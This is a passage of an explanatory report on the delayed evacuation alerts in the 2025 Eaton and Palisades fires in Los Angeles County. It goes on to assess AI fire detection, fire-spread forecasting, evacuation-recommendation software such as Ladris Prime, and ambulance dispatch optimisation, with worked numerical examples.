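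In the Palisades Fire, the command post passed the evacuation zones to the operations centre by phone call or text message. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025), citing the McChrystal review, reports that the whole process took 20 to 30 minutes in January 2025, compared with 30 to 60 minutes under the earlier system. Genasys executives said that an alert took five and a half minutes on average to get from the county to phones, and 14 minutes at worst, according to Government Technology. The company gave those figures while defending itself against criticism, but if they are roughly right, most of the delay came from people passing a decision to one another rather than from the software.

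### West Altadena through the night

The wind grounded every aircraft at 6:45 p.m., about half an hour after the first had taken off, and the command could no longer see the fire from above. The fire spread east at first. Most of the times below come from the account of the Eaton Fire that Los Angeles County extracted from the McChrystal review. The last comes from the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), which summarises a later investigation by another consulting firm, Citygate Associates.

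| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:48 p.m. | The county tells 12 zones, all east of Lake Avenue, to stay alert |
| 7:26 p.m. | The command requests the first evacuation orders, for seven zones |
| By 10:30 p.m. | Orders and warnings cover 27 more zones |
| 10:50 p.m. | Callers to 911 begin to report fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 1:12 to 3:00 a.m. | The command requests no further alerts for the Eaton Fire |
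| 2:18 a.m. | A crew radios that the fire seems to be moving west along the foothills |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The command requests orders and warnings west of Lake Avenue |
| 3:25 a.m. | The operations centre sends them |
| About 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

The fire department concludes from the Citygate investigation that its commanders did not delay the orders. The commanders began work on new orders as soon as they heard the 2:18 radio report, and the orders went out almost two hours before the main front arrived. But the wind was carrying embers well ahead of the front, and for people living near the first building that burned, the order came two and a half hours late. Both descriptions are accurate because the first measures the delay from when the commanders learned of the danger and the second from when the danger began.

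The fire chief initiated the Citygate investigation, and the department wrote the summary, so neither is fully independent. The finding that commanders acted quickly on what they knew still seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why they had so little information for so long.

The commanders did have some earlier hints from 911 calls west of Lake Avenue, but these reports were unconfirmed and came from a neighbourhood they believed was safe. McChrystal Group found that none of the addresses in those calls appears in the state's list of damaged buildings. The callers may have seen smoke or flames from somewhere else, or small fires in gardens or brush that went out before they damaged a building, which the list presumably would not show.

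Another possible hint is still disputed. Fire department staff in Altadena told McChrystal Group that they had suggested, shortly before midnight, evacuating the foothills as far west as La Cañada. The commanders did not remember this. Citygate later found two text messages, sent at 11:30 and 11:32 p.m., just after a phone call between the field and the command. The messages listed only two zones, both in Sierra Madre, east of Altadena, and both already under evacuation orders.

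The fire department says the texts confirm that the conversation was about Sierra Madre. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment that changes none of the original report's findings, states only that the texts do not confirm that anyone discussed evacuating Altadena. The caller could have mentioned other places aloud. If somebody did propose evacuating west Altadena at 11:23 p.m., they did so four hours before the order, and the texts do not mention it.

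Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists continuing reviews by the Governor's Office and the State Auditor, and an investigation of the county's response by the state's Attorney General.

### Authority, staff and systems

McChrystal Group's presentation to the county, *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), reports "no single point of failure" and describes a series of weaknesses. The first was that county policies contradicted one another on who could decide to issue a warning or an order, and did not set out a chain of command for the decision. The rules for sending the alert afterwards were clearer, according to Los Angeles County's (2025) summary of findings. The confusion was therefore about the decision that a forecast or a recommendation would inform.

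McChrystal Group recommended that, in fires, the fire department choose the evacuation zones, the sheriff's department carry out the evacuation, and the Office of Emergency Management send the messages. Firefighters and deputies in the field can still start an evacuation, but they have to tell the command post so that an official order can follow. During the Eaton Fire, some senior officers from both departments evacuated residents in person. McChrystal Group praised them but noted that doing so made it harder for them to keep an overview of the response.

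The second weakness was staffing. The Office of Emergency Management had 37 full-time employees for a county of nearly 10 million people, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies. The office began planning its staffing for the windstorm on 3 January, but one experienced employee was out of town at a training event, and less experienced people filled several key positions.

The evidence does not show that a shortage of trained staff delayed the evacuation orders for west Altadena. Nobody at the operations centre could have sent those orders earlier, because the command did not request them until 3:00 a.m. The shortage was still a serious risk. Only four employees had training on the new Genasys alerting software, which the county had signed up for in November, and the Eaton and Palisades fires together required 209 evacuation notifications while other fires burned in the county.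 McChrystal Group found, however, that the change of software did not appear to cause significant problems during the fires.

Incompatible systems had a more direct effect. Agencies used separate platforms that did not exchange data, field crews reported in different ways, and the sheriff's dispatch system was 38 years old. Poor mobile coverage made sharing information even harder. The county had bought the zone map partly to give everyone a common operating picture, but shared zone names do not show where the fire is.

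The loss of power and phone service affected residents as well as commanders. The electricity company had cut power to some lines to prevent new fires, and the Eaton Fire damaged others. McChrystal Group suggests that some residents may have received no alert because mobile towers lost power, mountains limited coverage or thick smoke weakened the signal. Most of the products in RAND's survey need a continuous internet connection, so many might have failed at the command post that night.

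Even residents who received an alert did not always leave. Some had to open a link for the full information, which is hard on a weak connection. Many of the county's other alerts reached only people who had signed up for them. Some older residents were not watching for alerts or could not easily leave without help, and the sheriff's department did not have enough vehicles to cover every street. People repeated on social media that the fire was moving east, which reassured those to the west. Altadena west of Eaton Canyon had not burned since the 1930s, and the state had not mapped the town as a high-hazard area.

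### The false alert of 9 January

Two days later the county sent a warning to too many people. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January the operations centre issued an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire, a new fire in the community of West Hills. Staff intended it for West Hills and two nearby cities, Calabasas and Agoura Hills, but it went to nearly 10 million people across the county and to some in neighbouring counties. Los Angeles County's official statement, *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), confusingly calls the message an evacuation order in one sentence and a warning in the next.

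Staff chose the correct area, but ordinary alerting software lost it, so this was not an AI error. A Genasys executive explained that the shape marking the area disappeared after staff had set up the alert, and that the system then defaulted to the whole county, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (2025). Genasys does use an algorithm that considers factors such as population density to draw alert areas, CBS News reports, but this fault occurred after staff had approved a correct area.

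The reason the shape disappeared is less clear. According to the county's letter, Genasys traced the fault to the second version of its user interface but could not reproduce it. Garcia's office investigated and, in a May 2025 report, found that county staff had coded the alert correctly (Insurance Journal, 2025). The report also suggested that McChrystal Group look further into Genasys's explanation, which involved a network disruption.

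McChrystal Group's review left out the incident. County officials told KNX News that the Kenneth Fire was outside the review's scope and that Garcia's report had already covered it. But Garcia had called for further investigation in that report. The review didn't include one, so the county may never learn exactly what went wrong.

The design flaw was that the software alerted everyone when the target area was missing. It could have held the message and shown the operator a warning that the area was missing, though the alert would then have reached nobody if no operator was watching. Genasys has since added an on-screen warning before a message goes to the whole county. This should catch the same fault if the software can still detect at that point that the area is missing.

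Human approval did not prevent the false alert, because the person who sent it saw a correct message on the screen. Staff discovered the mistake only when phones across the county received the warning, and they then cancelled it and sent a correction. Someone approving an AI tool's recommendation could likewise catch only the errors that are visible before the action takes effect.

Over the following days, some phones kept receiving old alerts that the county had cancelled. Federal officials initially attributed this to mobile towers storing the messages while they were without power and sending them when it returned. The county now puts the date and time in each message so that residents can recognise an old one.

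The false alert also added a step to each new evacuation alert while fires were still burning. From 10 to 30 January, the county asked the state's emergency office to send its mobile phone alerts. County staff still had to define the area and draft the wording, then wait for state staff to send the message.

### Which delays a better forecast could have shortened

The evacuation order came two and a half hours after the first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue. That time divides into three parts.

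For the first 83 minutes, from 12:55 to 2:18 a.m., the commanders did not believe that the fire threatened west Altadena. Better information could have helped most during this period. A forecast that showed the fire turning west would have given them a reason to evacuate the area before anyone saw flames there. But a fire forecast has to start from the fire's current position, and with the aircraft grounded, the commanders knew only roughly where the fire was. A model working from an old fire edge could have produced a precise forecast that put the fire in the wrong place.

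The model would also have needed to predict the wind and the embers. McChrystal Group describes a sudden shift in the fire's direction and a stronger wind at about 3:00 a.m., but the first building west of Lake Avenue was burning two hours earlier. Even a model that predicted the shift perfectly would have missed the first building fires if it ignored embers.

Another 42 minutes passed between the crew's radio report at 2:18 and the request to the operations centre at about 3:00. During that time, the commanders were working out which areas to evacuate and dealing with other emergencies, including a threat to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A forecast could have shortened this interval too, especially if it had come with a list of threatened zones, which some tools now compute.

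Relaying the decision from the command post to the operations centre and sending the alert took the last 25 minutes. A forecast could not have shortened that time. McChrystal Group recommended letting the employee at the command post update the zones directly in the software, which would remove a step.

By this count, better information might have saved up to 125 of the 150 minutes, and faster relaying up to 25. The first figure assumes that the commanders would have received a correct forecast, trusted it and acted on it immediately, before the first building caught fire. If relaying took 25 minutes and delivery to phones another five, they would have had to decide by about 12:25 to reach residents by 12:55. At 12:25, no building fire had been confirmed west of Lake Avenue, and the main front was still moving elsewhere.

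A forecast also would not have settled who had the authority to act on it. Mobile towers without power would still have needed it restored, and older residents would still have needed help getting into a car.

### Reforms by August 2026

One reform addresses the longest part of the delay without needing a forecast. Whenever the fire department orders a zone to evacuate, it now puts the adjacent zones under an evacuation warning, according to the county chief executive's *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2026). Had the rule applied in January 2025, an order for any zone on the east side of Lake Avenue would have triggered a warning across the street, possibly hours earlier. The rule also makes a badly placed zone boundary less dangerous. Inyo County, which also used Genasys zones, had to redraw some because they separated the two sides of a main street, according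 to Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*.

The rule produces a warning rather than an evacuation order, and only for neighbouring zones, so a home several zones further west might have received nothing. It will also warn many people whom the fire never reaches, and some of them may take the next warning less seriously. After the Eaton Fire, that drawback seems acceptable, at least where embers can travel faster than the command can track them.

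The county has been slower to settle who decides on evacuations. In August 2026, 19 months after the fires, department heads were still reviewing the final draft of the joint plan that sets out evacuation procedures. By then the fire department had its own written policy, and both it and the sheriff's department had given staff short guides to the evacuation process. Until all the departments adopt the joint plan, a commander could face some of the uncertainty that McChrystal Group criticised.

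The 2026–27 budget adds 44 positions to the Office of Emergency Management, and the county plans to reach 120 by 2028–29, about three times as many as in January 2025. The office was still recruiting in August, and new staff will need training. Its duty officers now practise sending alerts every month.

The technical changes mainly concern the shared map. Fire crews can now see the evacuation zones on the tablets they use to manage incidents, along with fire detections from FireGuard, a National Guard satellite programme. The tablets store some data for offline use, and the fire department has given chief officers satellite radios. The sheriff's new dispatch system is still being tested at a single station, and the fire department expects its own in 2028. The two departments have not yet written the agreement for sharing data between those systems.

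The county fire department is also piloting OroraTech, a service that uses AI to find hotspots in data from more than 25 satellites in near real time. The department hopes it will track fires and embers when aircraft cannot fly, information that commanders lacked between 12:55 and 2:18 a.m. Nicchitta gives no results from the pilot. The county would need to know how small a fire the service can detect through thick smoke, how quickly a detection reaches a commander's tablet, and how often the service gives false alarms.

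## Software that recommends wildfire evacuation orders

After the 2:18 a.m. radio report at the Eaton Fire, commanders still had to work out which zones to evacuate. A few companies now offer software that does some or all of this work. Baker reports in *Central Texas Fire Departments Adopt Wildfire Technology* that fire departments there are adopting a platform that identifies shelters, evacuation routes and waiting areas in under five minutes. In July, the Californian company Ladris announced Ladris Prime, which recommends the evacuation orders themselves (Ladris, 2026).

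Software that recommends evacuation orders locates the fire, forecasts when it will reach each evacuation zone, and simulates traffic to estimate how long each zone will take to clear. It then compares the arrival and clearance times to choose which zones should leave and in what order. Errors carry forward, so if the fire's edge is initially mapped two kilometres from its true position, the software can recommend evacuating the wrong neighbourhood first.

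### Finding the fire

California has the largest public record of AI fire detection. ALERTCalifornia, a programme at the University of California San Diego, runs more than 1,200 cameras on towers and mountaintops. According to Government Technology, each camera turns full circle every two minutes, and AI software from DigitalPath searches the pictures for smoke. When the software finds smoke, it alerts the state fire agency, CAL FIRE, with an estimated location and a percentage of certainty. ALERTCalifornia says trained staff then check the picture before crews respond.

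One early success came near Grass Valley on 11 September 2023. The software flagged smoke at 5:19 a.m., and firefighters were already there when the first 911 call came at 6:01. They held the fire to less than a quarter of an acre.

The programme's results have improved each year. In its first season the AI detected over 1,200 fires and beat 911 calls more than 30 percent of the time, according to ALERTCalifornia. Government Technology reports that in 2024 the cameras picked up 1,668 (22 percent) of the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's area, including 636 (about 8 percent of the total) before a 911 call. *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025) gives CAL FIRE's slightly different wording, "before a dispatch record". For 2025 a CAL FIRE official claims 3,600 detected fires, over half of them ahead of any 911 report. The claim appears in *Statewide Camera Network and AI Advance Early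 Wildfire Detection Across California*, a press release from Axis Communications, which makes the cameras. Elsewhere the release describes the 3,600 more loosely, as incidents where the programme "supported response efforts".

ALERTCalifornia does not seem to publish a false-alarm rate. The closest figures to one are from the first two months of use in 2023, when the AI alerted CAL FIRE to 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and the agency confirmed 77 as fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires* (2023). The other 51, or 40 percent, may have included real fires that went out before anyone found them. *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), an article published by the programme's partner Microsoft, reports the 77 confirmed fires but omits the total of 128 incidents.

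The causes of false alarms are better known. Clouds, dust and a truck with a smoky exhaust can trigger them, according to The Express Tribune, and FireRescue1 reports that the software's developers had to train it to ignore steam from geothermal fields in Sonoma County. The system now processes more than 7 million images a day. If it wrongly flagged one image in 100,000, staff would have 70 false alarms to check each day. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would have 7,000.

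Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of false alarms but misses more faint smoke. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set two small detectors to catch 95 percent of the images that contained fire or smoke. They met the target overall, but caught only about 91 to 92 percent of the images with smoke alone, which are the ones that matter for early warning. General-purpose AI models are much worse at this task. In *AI4Fire* (2026), six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, found 51 to 64 percent of smoke frames from 17 fires. Their false-alarm rates were between zero and 2.4 percent, but these were based on fewer than a hundred clear frames, far too few to measure the rates that matter at 7 million images a day.

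Distance limits the cameras too. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) calculated that 49.8 percent of 817 fires in 2024 started within 10 kilometres of an ALERTCalifornia camera, and 92.8 percent within 32 kilometres. These figures are upper limits on the share of fires the cameras could detect, because the calculation assumes perfect detection within range. The paper argues for a drone network as an alternative, so it may emphasise the cameras' gaps. A newer AI model may detect fires sooner. ALERTCalifornia's *New collaboration expands capabilities and enhances natural disaster resilience* reports preliminary detections up to 10 to 30 minutes earlier than with the programme's present system.

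Earlier detection adds little in a city, where residents report a fire by phone almost as soon as it starts. With a fast fire at the edge of a town, predicting where it will go next is harder than detecting it.

### Forecasting the spread

Most operational forecasts use some version of the Rothermel model, a set of equations from the 1970s. In simplified form:

rate of spread = R₀ × (1 + wind factor + slope factor)

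R₀ is the speed at which the fire would move through a given fuel on flat ground in still air. Suppose R₀ is 0.2 kilometres an hour for dry grass, the slope factor is 2 and the wind factor is 12. The fire then moves at 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 12), or 3 kilometres an hour. If stronger wind raises the wind factor to 17, the speed is 4 kilometres an hour. In a wind-driven fire the wind factor is by far the largest term, so an error in the wind forecast carries over almost directly into the predicted arrival time.

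The software divides a map of the land into cells, gives each one a fuel type and a slope, and calculates when the fire will spread from a burning cell to its neighbours. A zone's arrival time is when the first cell inside it burns, or when the first cell on its only exit road burns, if that is sooner.

Satellites are the main substitute for tracking a fire's current position when aircraft cannot fly, but they measure it coarsely and only at intervals. *Generative Algorithms for Wildfire Progression Reconstruction from Multi-Modal Satellite Active Fire Measurements* (2025) used AI to fill in the gaps and compared the result with infrared maps from aircraft. For three fires, the reconstruction covered more than 90 percent of the burned area. It missed fine detail along the fire's edge, which is a problem when officials must decide which side of a street to evacuate.

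### How accurate the forecasts are

Researchers tested several new fire-spread models in 2025 and 2026 by replaying past fires or experiments. None of the tests measured how a model performed for a commander during a live fire. Many of the papers are preprints and may not have been peer reviewed yet.

Fire-spread models do best under controlled conditions, such as experimental burns, which are small and whose fuel and wind are unusually well known. *ADfiRe* (Vogiatzoglou, 2026) compared a new heat-transfer model and the Rothermel model with measurements from such burns, and the new model's predicted speeds and intensities agreed closely with the data.

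The errors are larger on real wildfires. *Neural-Parameterized Cellular Automata for Wildfire Spread* (2026) simulated six fires over 20 days and scored each by overlap, the area in both the forecast and the real fire divided by the area in either. The most accurate forecast averaged 0.74. If the forecast and the real fire are the same size, about 15 percent of each lies outside the other. This forecast overestimated the spread on the eastern side in the later days, probably because the model gave too much weight to wind speed. A score over days and weeks is only a rough guide to accuracy in the first three hours, when most evacuation orders go out.

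*Short-term forecasting of wildfire spread* (2026) reports a pattern of errors that is more worrying for evacuations. The paper tested a method from epidemiology on the 2017 Haypress fire. The forecast followed the fire edge closely when it moved only a little between observations, but when the edge jumped, the forecast got the direction right and underestimated the distance. Its score for ranking the cells most likely to burn fell to 0.650, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An older model, with a component that handled jumps better, did well at the same point. People most need to leave when the fire makes large jumps, so an average score over all periods can make a model look better for evacuations than it is.

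Embers cause many such jumps, and some tests leave embers out. *Fire-EnSF* (2025) used newly observed fire edges to correct running forecasts of four fires, which is a sensible way to stop errors from building up. But it set the probability that an ember starts a new fire to zero. A forecast with that setting could not have predicted that embers would ignite the first buildings west of Lake Avenue.

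Houses also make a fire's spread hard to predict, because many fuel maps treat built-up land as unburnable. In one of the six fires in the cellular-automata paper, 41.3 percent of the fire burned outside mapped vegetation, and the model had to learn that those areas could burn. In August 2026, a fire in Spokane, Washington, spread from building to building in gusts of 44 miles an hour, according to Verisk's *Spokane, WA Fires* (2026). Firefighting also changes how a fire spreads. The Orange County Fire Authority in California plans to test software that simulates how actions such as containment lines would alter a fire's path, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. FD to test software simulating wildfire response* (2026).

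Software can show the uncertainty in a fire forecast by reporting a range from an ensemble, as hurricane forecasters do, but the range has to reflect the forecast's likely error. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) produced such ranges for 12 fires and compared the stated uncertainty with the actual error. The correlation averaged 0.45, so the stated uncertainty accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the error. A commander who relaxed wherever the stated uncertainty was low would therefore sometimes be wrong.

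### Clearance time and the order of zones

The traffic simulation starts with the number of vehicles in each zone. It assigns each vehicle a departure time and a route, then moves the vehicles along roads that can carry a limited number an hour. In a town with one way out, dividing the number of vehicles by the road's hourly capacity gives nearly the same clearance time. If 3,000 vehicles have to leave by a road that carries 900 an hour, clearance takes 200 minutes. A 2025 study for Berkeley, California, estimated that clearing more than 20,000 residents from the hills could take up to four hours, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Faster, fiercer wildfires are testing evacuation plans*.

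The order in which zones leave matters even when the total evacuation time stays the same. Suppose 1,000 of the vehicles are in zone A, which the fire will reach in 100 minutes, and 2,000 are in zone B, which has much longer. If both zones leave together and take turns at the junction, zone A needs 133 minutes and the fire catches its last cars. If zone A leaves first, it is empty after 67 minutes. Both sequences take 200 minutes in total. The software is meant to find sequences that clear each zone in time when there are 40 zones, a dozen junctions and a fire that may change direction.

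The fire reaches the town after 240 minutes in the median forecast, with half of the runs earlier and half later, and after 150 minutes in the fast case. If the order takes 25 minutes to issue, about as long as relaying a decision took in Los Angeles, the last car leaves after 225 minutes. That is 15 minutes before the fire arrives in the median forecast, but 75 minutes after it arrives in the fast case.

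| | Fire arrives after 240 minutes (median) | Fire arrives after 150 minutes (fast case) |
|---|---|---|
| Order issued at once | Last car out 40 minutes before the fire | 750 vehicles still inside |
| Order issued after 25 minutes | Last car out 15 minutes before the fire | 1,125 vehicles still inside |

If the fire arrives before 150 minutes in one run in ten, and the other arrival times spread smoothly around the median, the fire arrives before the last car is out in a little over 40 percent of the runs. A screen that showed only the median would hide this risk, because it would show the last car getting out 15 minutes before the fire arrives.

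In the fast case, even an immediate order leaves 750 vehicles in the fire's path, so no recommendation about when to evacuate would be enough. The town could also open a second road, empty the most exposed streets on high-danger days, or prepare temporary refuges such as large car parks.

### What goes wrong on the road

The 200-minute clearance time holds only if the road keeps its full capacity. If a crash halves that capacity for an hour, 450 fewer vehicles get through in that hour and clearance takes 30 minutes longer. The last car then leaves after 255 minutes, later than the median fire. *A Simulation-Based Framework for Leveraging Shared Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Disaster Evacuations* (2025) compared seven ways of evacuating a rural area and found that road closures lengthened clearance most when everyone used a private car. Shared self-driving vehicles shortened clearance, but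 only in simulation, and few rural counties could send a fleet of them.

Police also redirect traffic during an evacuation. In the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, cars from one neighbourhood converged on two streets, and officers relieved the queue by diverting traffic to a shopping centre. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026) recreated the evacuation to test whether better control of the junctions would have helped. It optimised traffic over short periods because predicting the whole evacuation from current data was not feasible. If that is right, software that recommends a long sequence of orders should treat the later ones as provisional.

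Residents' behavior is the hardest part to predict. In a 2019 drill in Roxborough Park, Colorado, which *A Relaxation-Based Decomposition Approach for Solving a Supported-Evacuation Problem in Wildfires* (2026) uses as a case study, some of the 143 participating households took more than an hour to start leaving, although they knew about the drill in advance. A road that carries 900 cars an hour could carry one car from each household in less than ten minutes, so in a small community the slowest household can determine the clearance time. In the town of 3,000 vehicles, someone who starts an hour late usually joins a queue that is still there, so the delay has less effect on the clearance time.

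A drill cannot show how many people will refuse to leave, and data from real fires are only beginning to show this. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) compared the number of Facebook users in each small map square during the Palisades and Eaton fires with the normal number. It treated any shortfall as departures and multiplied them by the time since the evacuation order, so ten people leaving 30 minutes after the order count as 300 person-minutes of delay. Such data could test a simulation's assumptions about departure, although the method may count a phone that loses its signal as a person who has left.

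### The cost of ordering too early

An evacuation order issued earlier to allow for a fast fire rests on a less certain forecast, so it empties more zones that the fire never reaches. Cars from those zones slow other evacuees and the fire engines coming the other way. Moving frail people is itself dangerous. OPB (2026) reports that one woman died from medical complications while evacuating from a nursing home during the August 2026 Spokane fires. People also tire of repeated warnings. Alan Murray, who studies wildfire evacuation at the University of California at Santa Barbara, told The Spokesman-Review that residents there have had so many warnings that they react with "eh, not again".

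To balance needless evacuations against missed ones, officials should order people out when the chance that the fire will catch them exceeds the harm of a needless evacuation divided by the harm of a missed one. If they judge a missed evacuation to be 20 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 5 percent. If they judge it to be 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent, which means accepting many more false alarms.

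Any software that recommends evacuation orders contains such a ratio, even if its designers never wrote it down. Whoever sets the ratio makes a large part of the decision in advance. An incident commander who approves orders one at a time during a fire may never see it, so the agency should choose the ratio before the fire season starts.

### Ladris Prime

Ladris describes Prime as "an autonomous decision-support system" for incident commanders. According to the company, it calculates a recommended sequence of evacuation orders from live incident data and updates the sequence as conditions change. A separate Ladris service supplies Prime by linking fire detection, spread forecasting and tactics. "Autonomous" seems to refer only to the calculation, since the system requires human approval, at least on paper. An incident commander reviews and issues each recommended action, and the system neither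 acts by itself nor communicates with crews in the field.

Only a select group of government partners has Prime now. Ladris is using their live incidents and feedback to calibrate its models before a wider release for the 2027 fire season, and expects to continue calibrating them through the 2026–27 season. The company says it serves nearly 100 agencies in eight states, but that figure covers all its products.

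All of this comes from Ladris, whose announcement contains no test results, and there seems to be no independent evidence about Prime yet. The closest published research is a conference paper from Old Dominion University in Virginia, co-written by Ladris's chief technology officer. According to Ladris (2026), the paper used models from both organisations to find the combinations of traffic, road layout and behaviour that slow an evacuation most. Knowing these combinations is useful for planning. Ladris also presents the paper as validation of its work, but the study did not test Prime, and finding a model's worst cases does not show that the model matches a real evacuation.

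Independent reporting covers the company's older planning software. *Officials eye AI to plan wildfire evacuations* (Eller, July 2025) describes its use around Colorado Springs under an 18-month contract worth more than $100,000. Andrew Notbohm, who directs the regional emergency office, found it much easier to use than the free alternative from Old Dominion. John Vincent, the fire chief of nearby Palmer Lake, tried it for planning but said his department would rely on experience and training in a real emergency. An official in San José, California, told San José Spotlight, "We make the decisions", and added that nobody can rely on AI by itself.

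Spokane had a contract with Ladris and let residents simulate their own evacuations, with options for blocked roads and early orders, according to the City of Spokane's *Plan Your Wildfire Evacuation with Confidence*. In August 2026, the fires forced more than 65,000 people out and damaged over 800 structures. City officials credited an evacuation drill in April with helping residents prepare. No public account seems to show that anyone used Ladris software to choose the evacuation orders, so the outcome is not evidence for or against the software.

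An evacuation sequence that updates continuously can also flip back and forth, as hurricane track forecasts do. If zone 5 is first on the list at 4:10 and third at 4:15, the commander has to decide whether the fire has changed or only the model's output has. Ladris has not explained how Prime handles this.

Requiring the commander's approval protects residents only if the commander can tell a good recommendation from a bad one in the minutes available, and people often do this poorly under pressure. It would help if the screen showed the age of the fire-edge data, the fire's arrival time in the fast-case forecast, and the number of vehicles still inside each zone. The commander could then reject a recommended order because its data were old, without redoing the forecast.

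Even if a recommendation reaches the incident commander in seconds, it still has to pass through the sheriff or police and the staff who send the alert after it is approved. The county can shorten this process only by connecting the systems or changing the procedure. When a fire crosses a county line, incompatible systems also leave blank spots on regional maps. In February, Ladris (2026) launched a free format for sharing evacuation zones to address this problem.

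A fair test of Prime would replay past fires using only the data that commanders had at the time. For the Eaton Fire, with aircraft grounded, that would be a fire perimeter several hours old and a few unconfirmed 911 calls from west of Lake Avenue. The test would show when Prime would have recommended evacuating west Altadena, and how many zones it would have recommended evacuating unnecessarily by then.

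## Choosing which ambulance or fire engine to send

Dispatchers choose vehicles all day, whereas evacuation orders are rare. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (Mukhopadhyay, 2023), people in the United States make more than 240 million emergency medical calls a year. Dispatchers usually send the nearest free vehicle. This rule is quick and easy to defend, but it ignores the next caller, who may live in the area that the vehicle has left uncovered. Planning software tries to account for that caller too, which sometimes means sending the first caller a vehicle from further away.

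### Four linked problems

Mukhopadhyay divides the work into prediction, detection, placement and dispatch. Prediction means estimating how many incidents each part of a city will have, and when. Many models use the Poisson distribution, which turns an average rate into the chance of a given number of calls. If a district averages one call an hour, the chance of at least one call in the next ten minutes is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15 percent. Road accidents are harder to model this way because most roads have none in most hours, so the data are mostly zeros.

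Detection means learning of an incident, ideally before anyone phones. Traffic cameras, social media posts and reports from navigation apps can all reveal a crash early, though they also produce false alerts. Software can also listen to the emergency call, as in a Copenhagen trial on cardiac arrest. Placement means choosing where free vehicles wait, and dispatch means choosing which of them to send. Each step depends on the one before. If a poor forecast puts ambulances in the wrong places, even the nearest one is far away.

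A common way to choose the waiting places is to maximise the number of calls that a free ambulance can reach in time:

expected calls covered = Σ dᵢ × (1 − q^nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the expected number of calls a day in district i, nᵢ is the number of ambulances stationed within, say, eight minutes of it, and q is the share of the time that an ambulance is busy. The term q^nᵢ is the chance that all the district's nearby ambulances are busy at once, assuming that they are busy independently of each other. This assumption is least accurate on a busy night. Older formulas left out q and treated every ambulance as always available at its station, which Mukhopadhyay considers a major shortcoming.

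If q is 0.3, a district's first ambulance covers 70 percent of its calls, a second raises that to 91 percent and a third to about 97 percent. Suppose a busy district has ten calls a day, a quiet one has two, and they are too far apart to share an ambulance. The first ambulance goes to the busy district, where it covers seven calls a day. The second goes there too, because it adds 2.1 calls, compared with 1.4 in the quiet district, and the third goes to the quiet district.

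### The two-ambulance example

Researchers usually model dispatch as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The state records where each vehicle is, whether it is free and which calls are waiting. The action is the choice of vehicle, which changes the state in which the next call arrives. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy minimises the expected value of a chosen measure, usually response time, over all calls. The nearest-vehicle rule minimises response time for the present call only.

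Suppose ambulance X is six minutes from a caller and ambulance Y is eight. X also covers a busy district, which it could reach in six minutes and Y could reach in 20. Let p be the probability that a second call comes from that district before other cover is available. The expected total response time is 6 + 20p minutes if the dispatcher sends X to the first call and 8 + 6p minutes if the dispatcher sends Y. Y is therefore the better choice when p is greater than 1/7, or about 14.3 percent.

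| Chance of a second call | Send X (minutes) | Send Y (minutes) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 | 8.3 | X, by 1.3 |
| 12% | 8.4 | 8.7 | X, by 0.3 |
| 16% | 9.2 | 9.0 | Y, by 0.2 |
| 50% | 16.0 | 11.0 | Y, by 5.0 |

A small error in p can reverse the advice. If the busy district averages one call an hour and another ambulance will be free to cover it in nine minutes, p is 13.9 percent and the software recommends X. If a delay at the hospital makes that ten minutes, p is 15.4 percent and the software recommends Y. An error in the travel times can also reverse the advice. If traffic delays X by two minutes, both ambulances reach the caller at the same time, and Y is better whatever the value of p.

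Near the threshold, the wrong choice adds little delay on average. If the software estimates p at 16 percent and the true figure is 12, sending Y adds about 20 seconds in expectation. But the first caller is certain to wait two minutes longer. Over 100 such calls at a true p of 16 percent, sending Y delays the first callers by 200 minutes in total and saves 16 second callers 14 minutes each, or 224 minutes. In the other 84 cases no second call comes, and the first caller's extra wait benefits no one.

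A two-minute delay matters far more for a cardiac arrest than for a sprained ankle. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, 2025) cites a Canadian study of cardiac arrest in which each further minute before defibrillation reduced the chance of survival by 23 percent. At that rate, two minutes would reduce it by about 41 percent. The formula can account for urgency by counting each of the first caller's minutes w times, which raises the threshold from 1/7 to w/7. If a minute matters seven times as much to the first caller as to the likely second one, no value of p justifies sending Y.

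### How tree search compares futures

A real city has dozens of vehicles and a long series of later calls, so nobody can write out the sum by hand. A group at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, used tree search instead. *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps.

When a call arrives, the software generates ten possible futures, each a timed list of later calls drawn from the prediction model. It then lists the vehicles worth considering. With the settings for Nashville's full fleet, these are the vehicles that would take no more than 1.5 times as long as the quickest one, so Y would qualify in the example. For each candidate, the software simulates every future and adds up the response times, giving less weight to later calls. Later dispatches can also branch into several options, so the search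 forms a tree. Beyond a set depth, the software stops branching and assumes that the nearest vehicle goes. It averages each candidate's score over the ten futures and recommends the vehicle with the lowest average.

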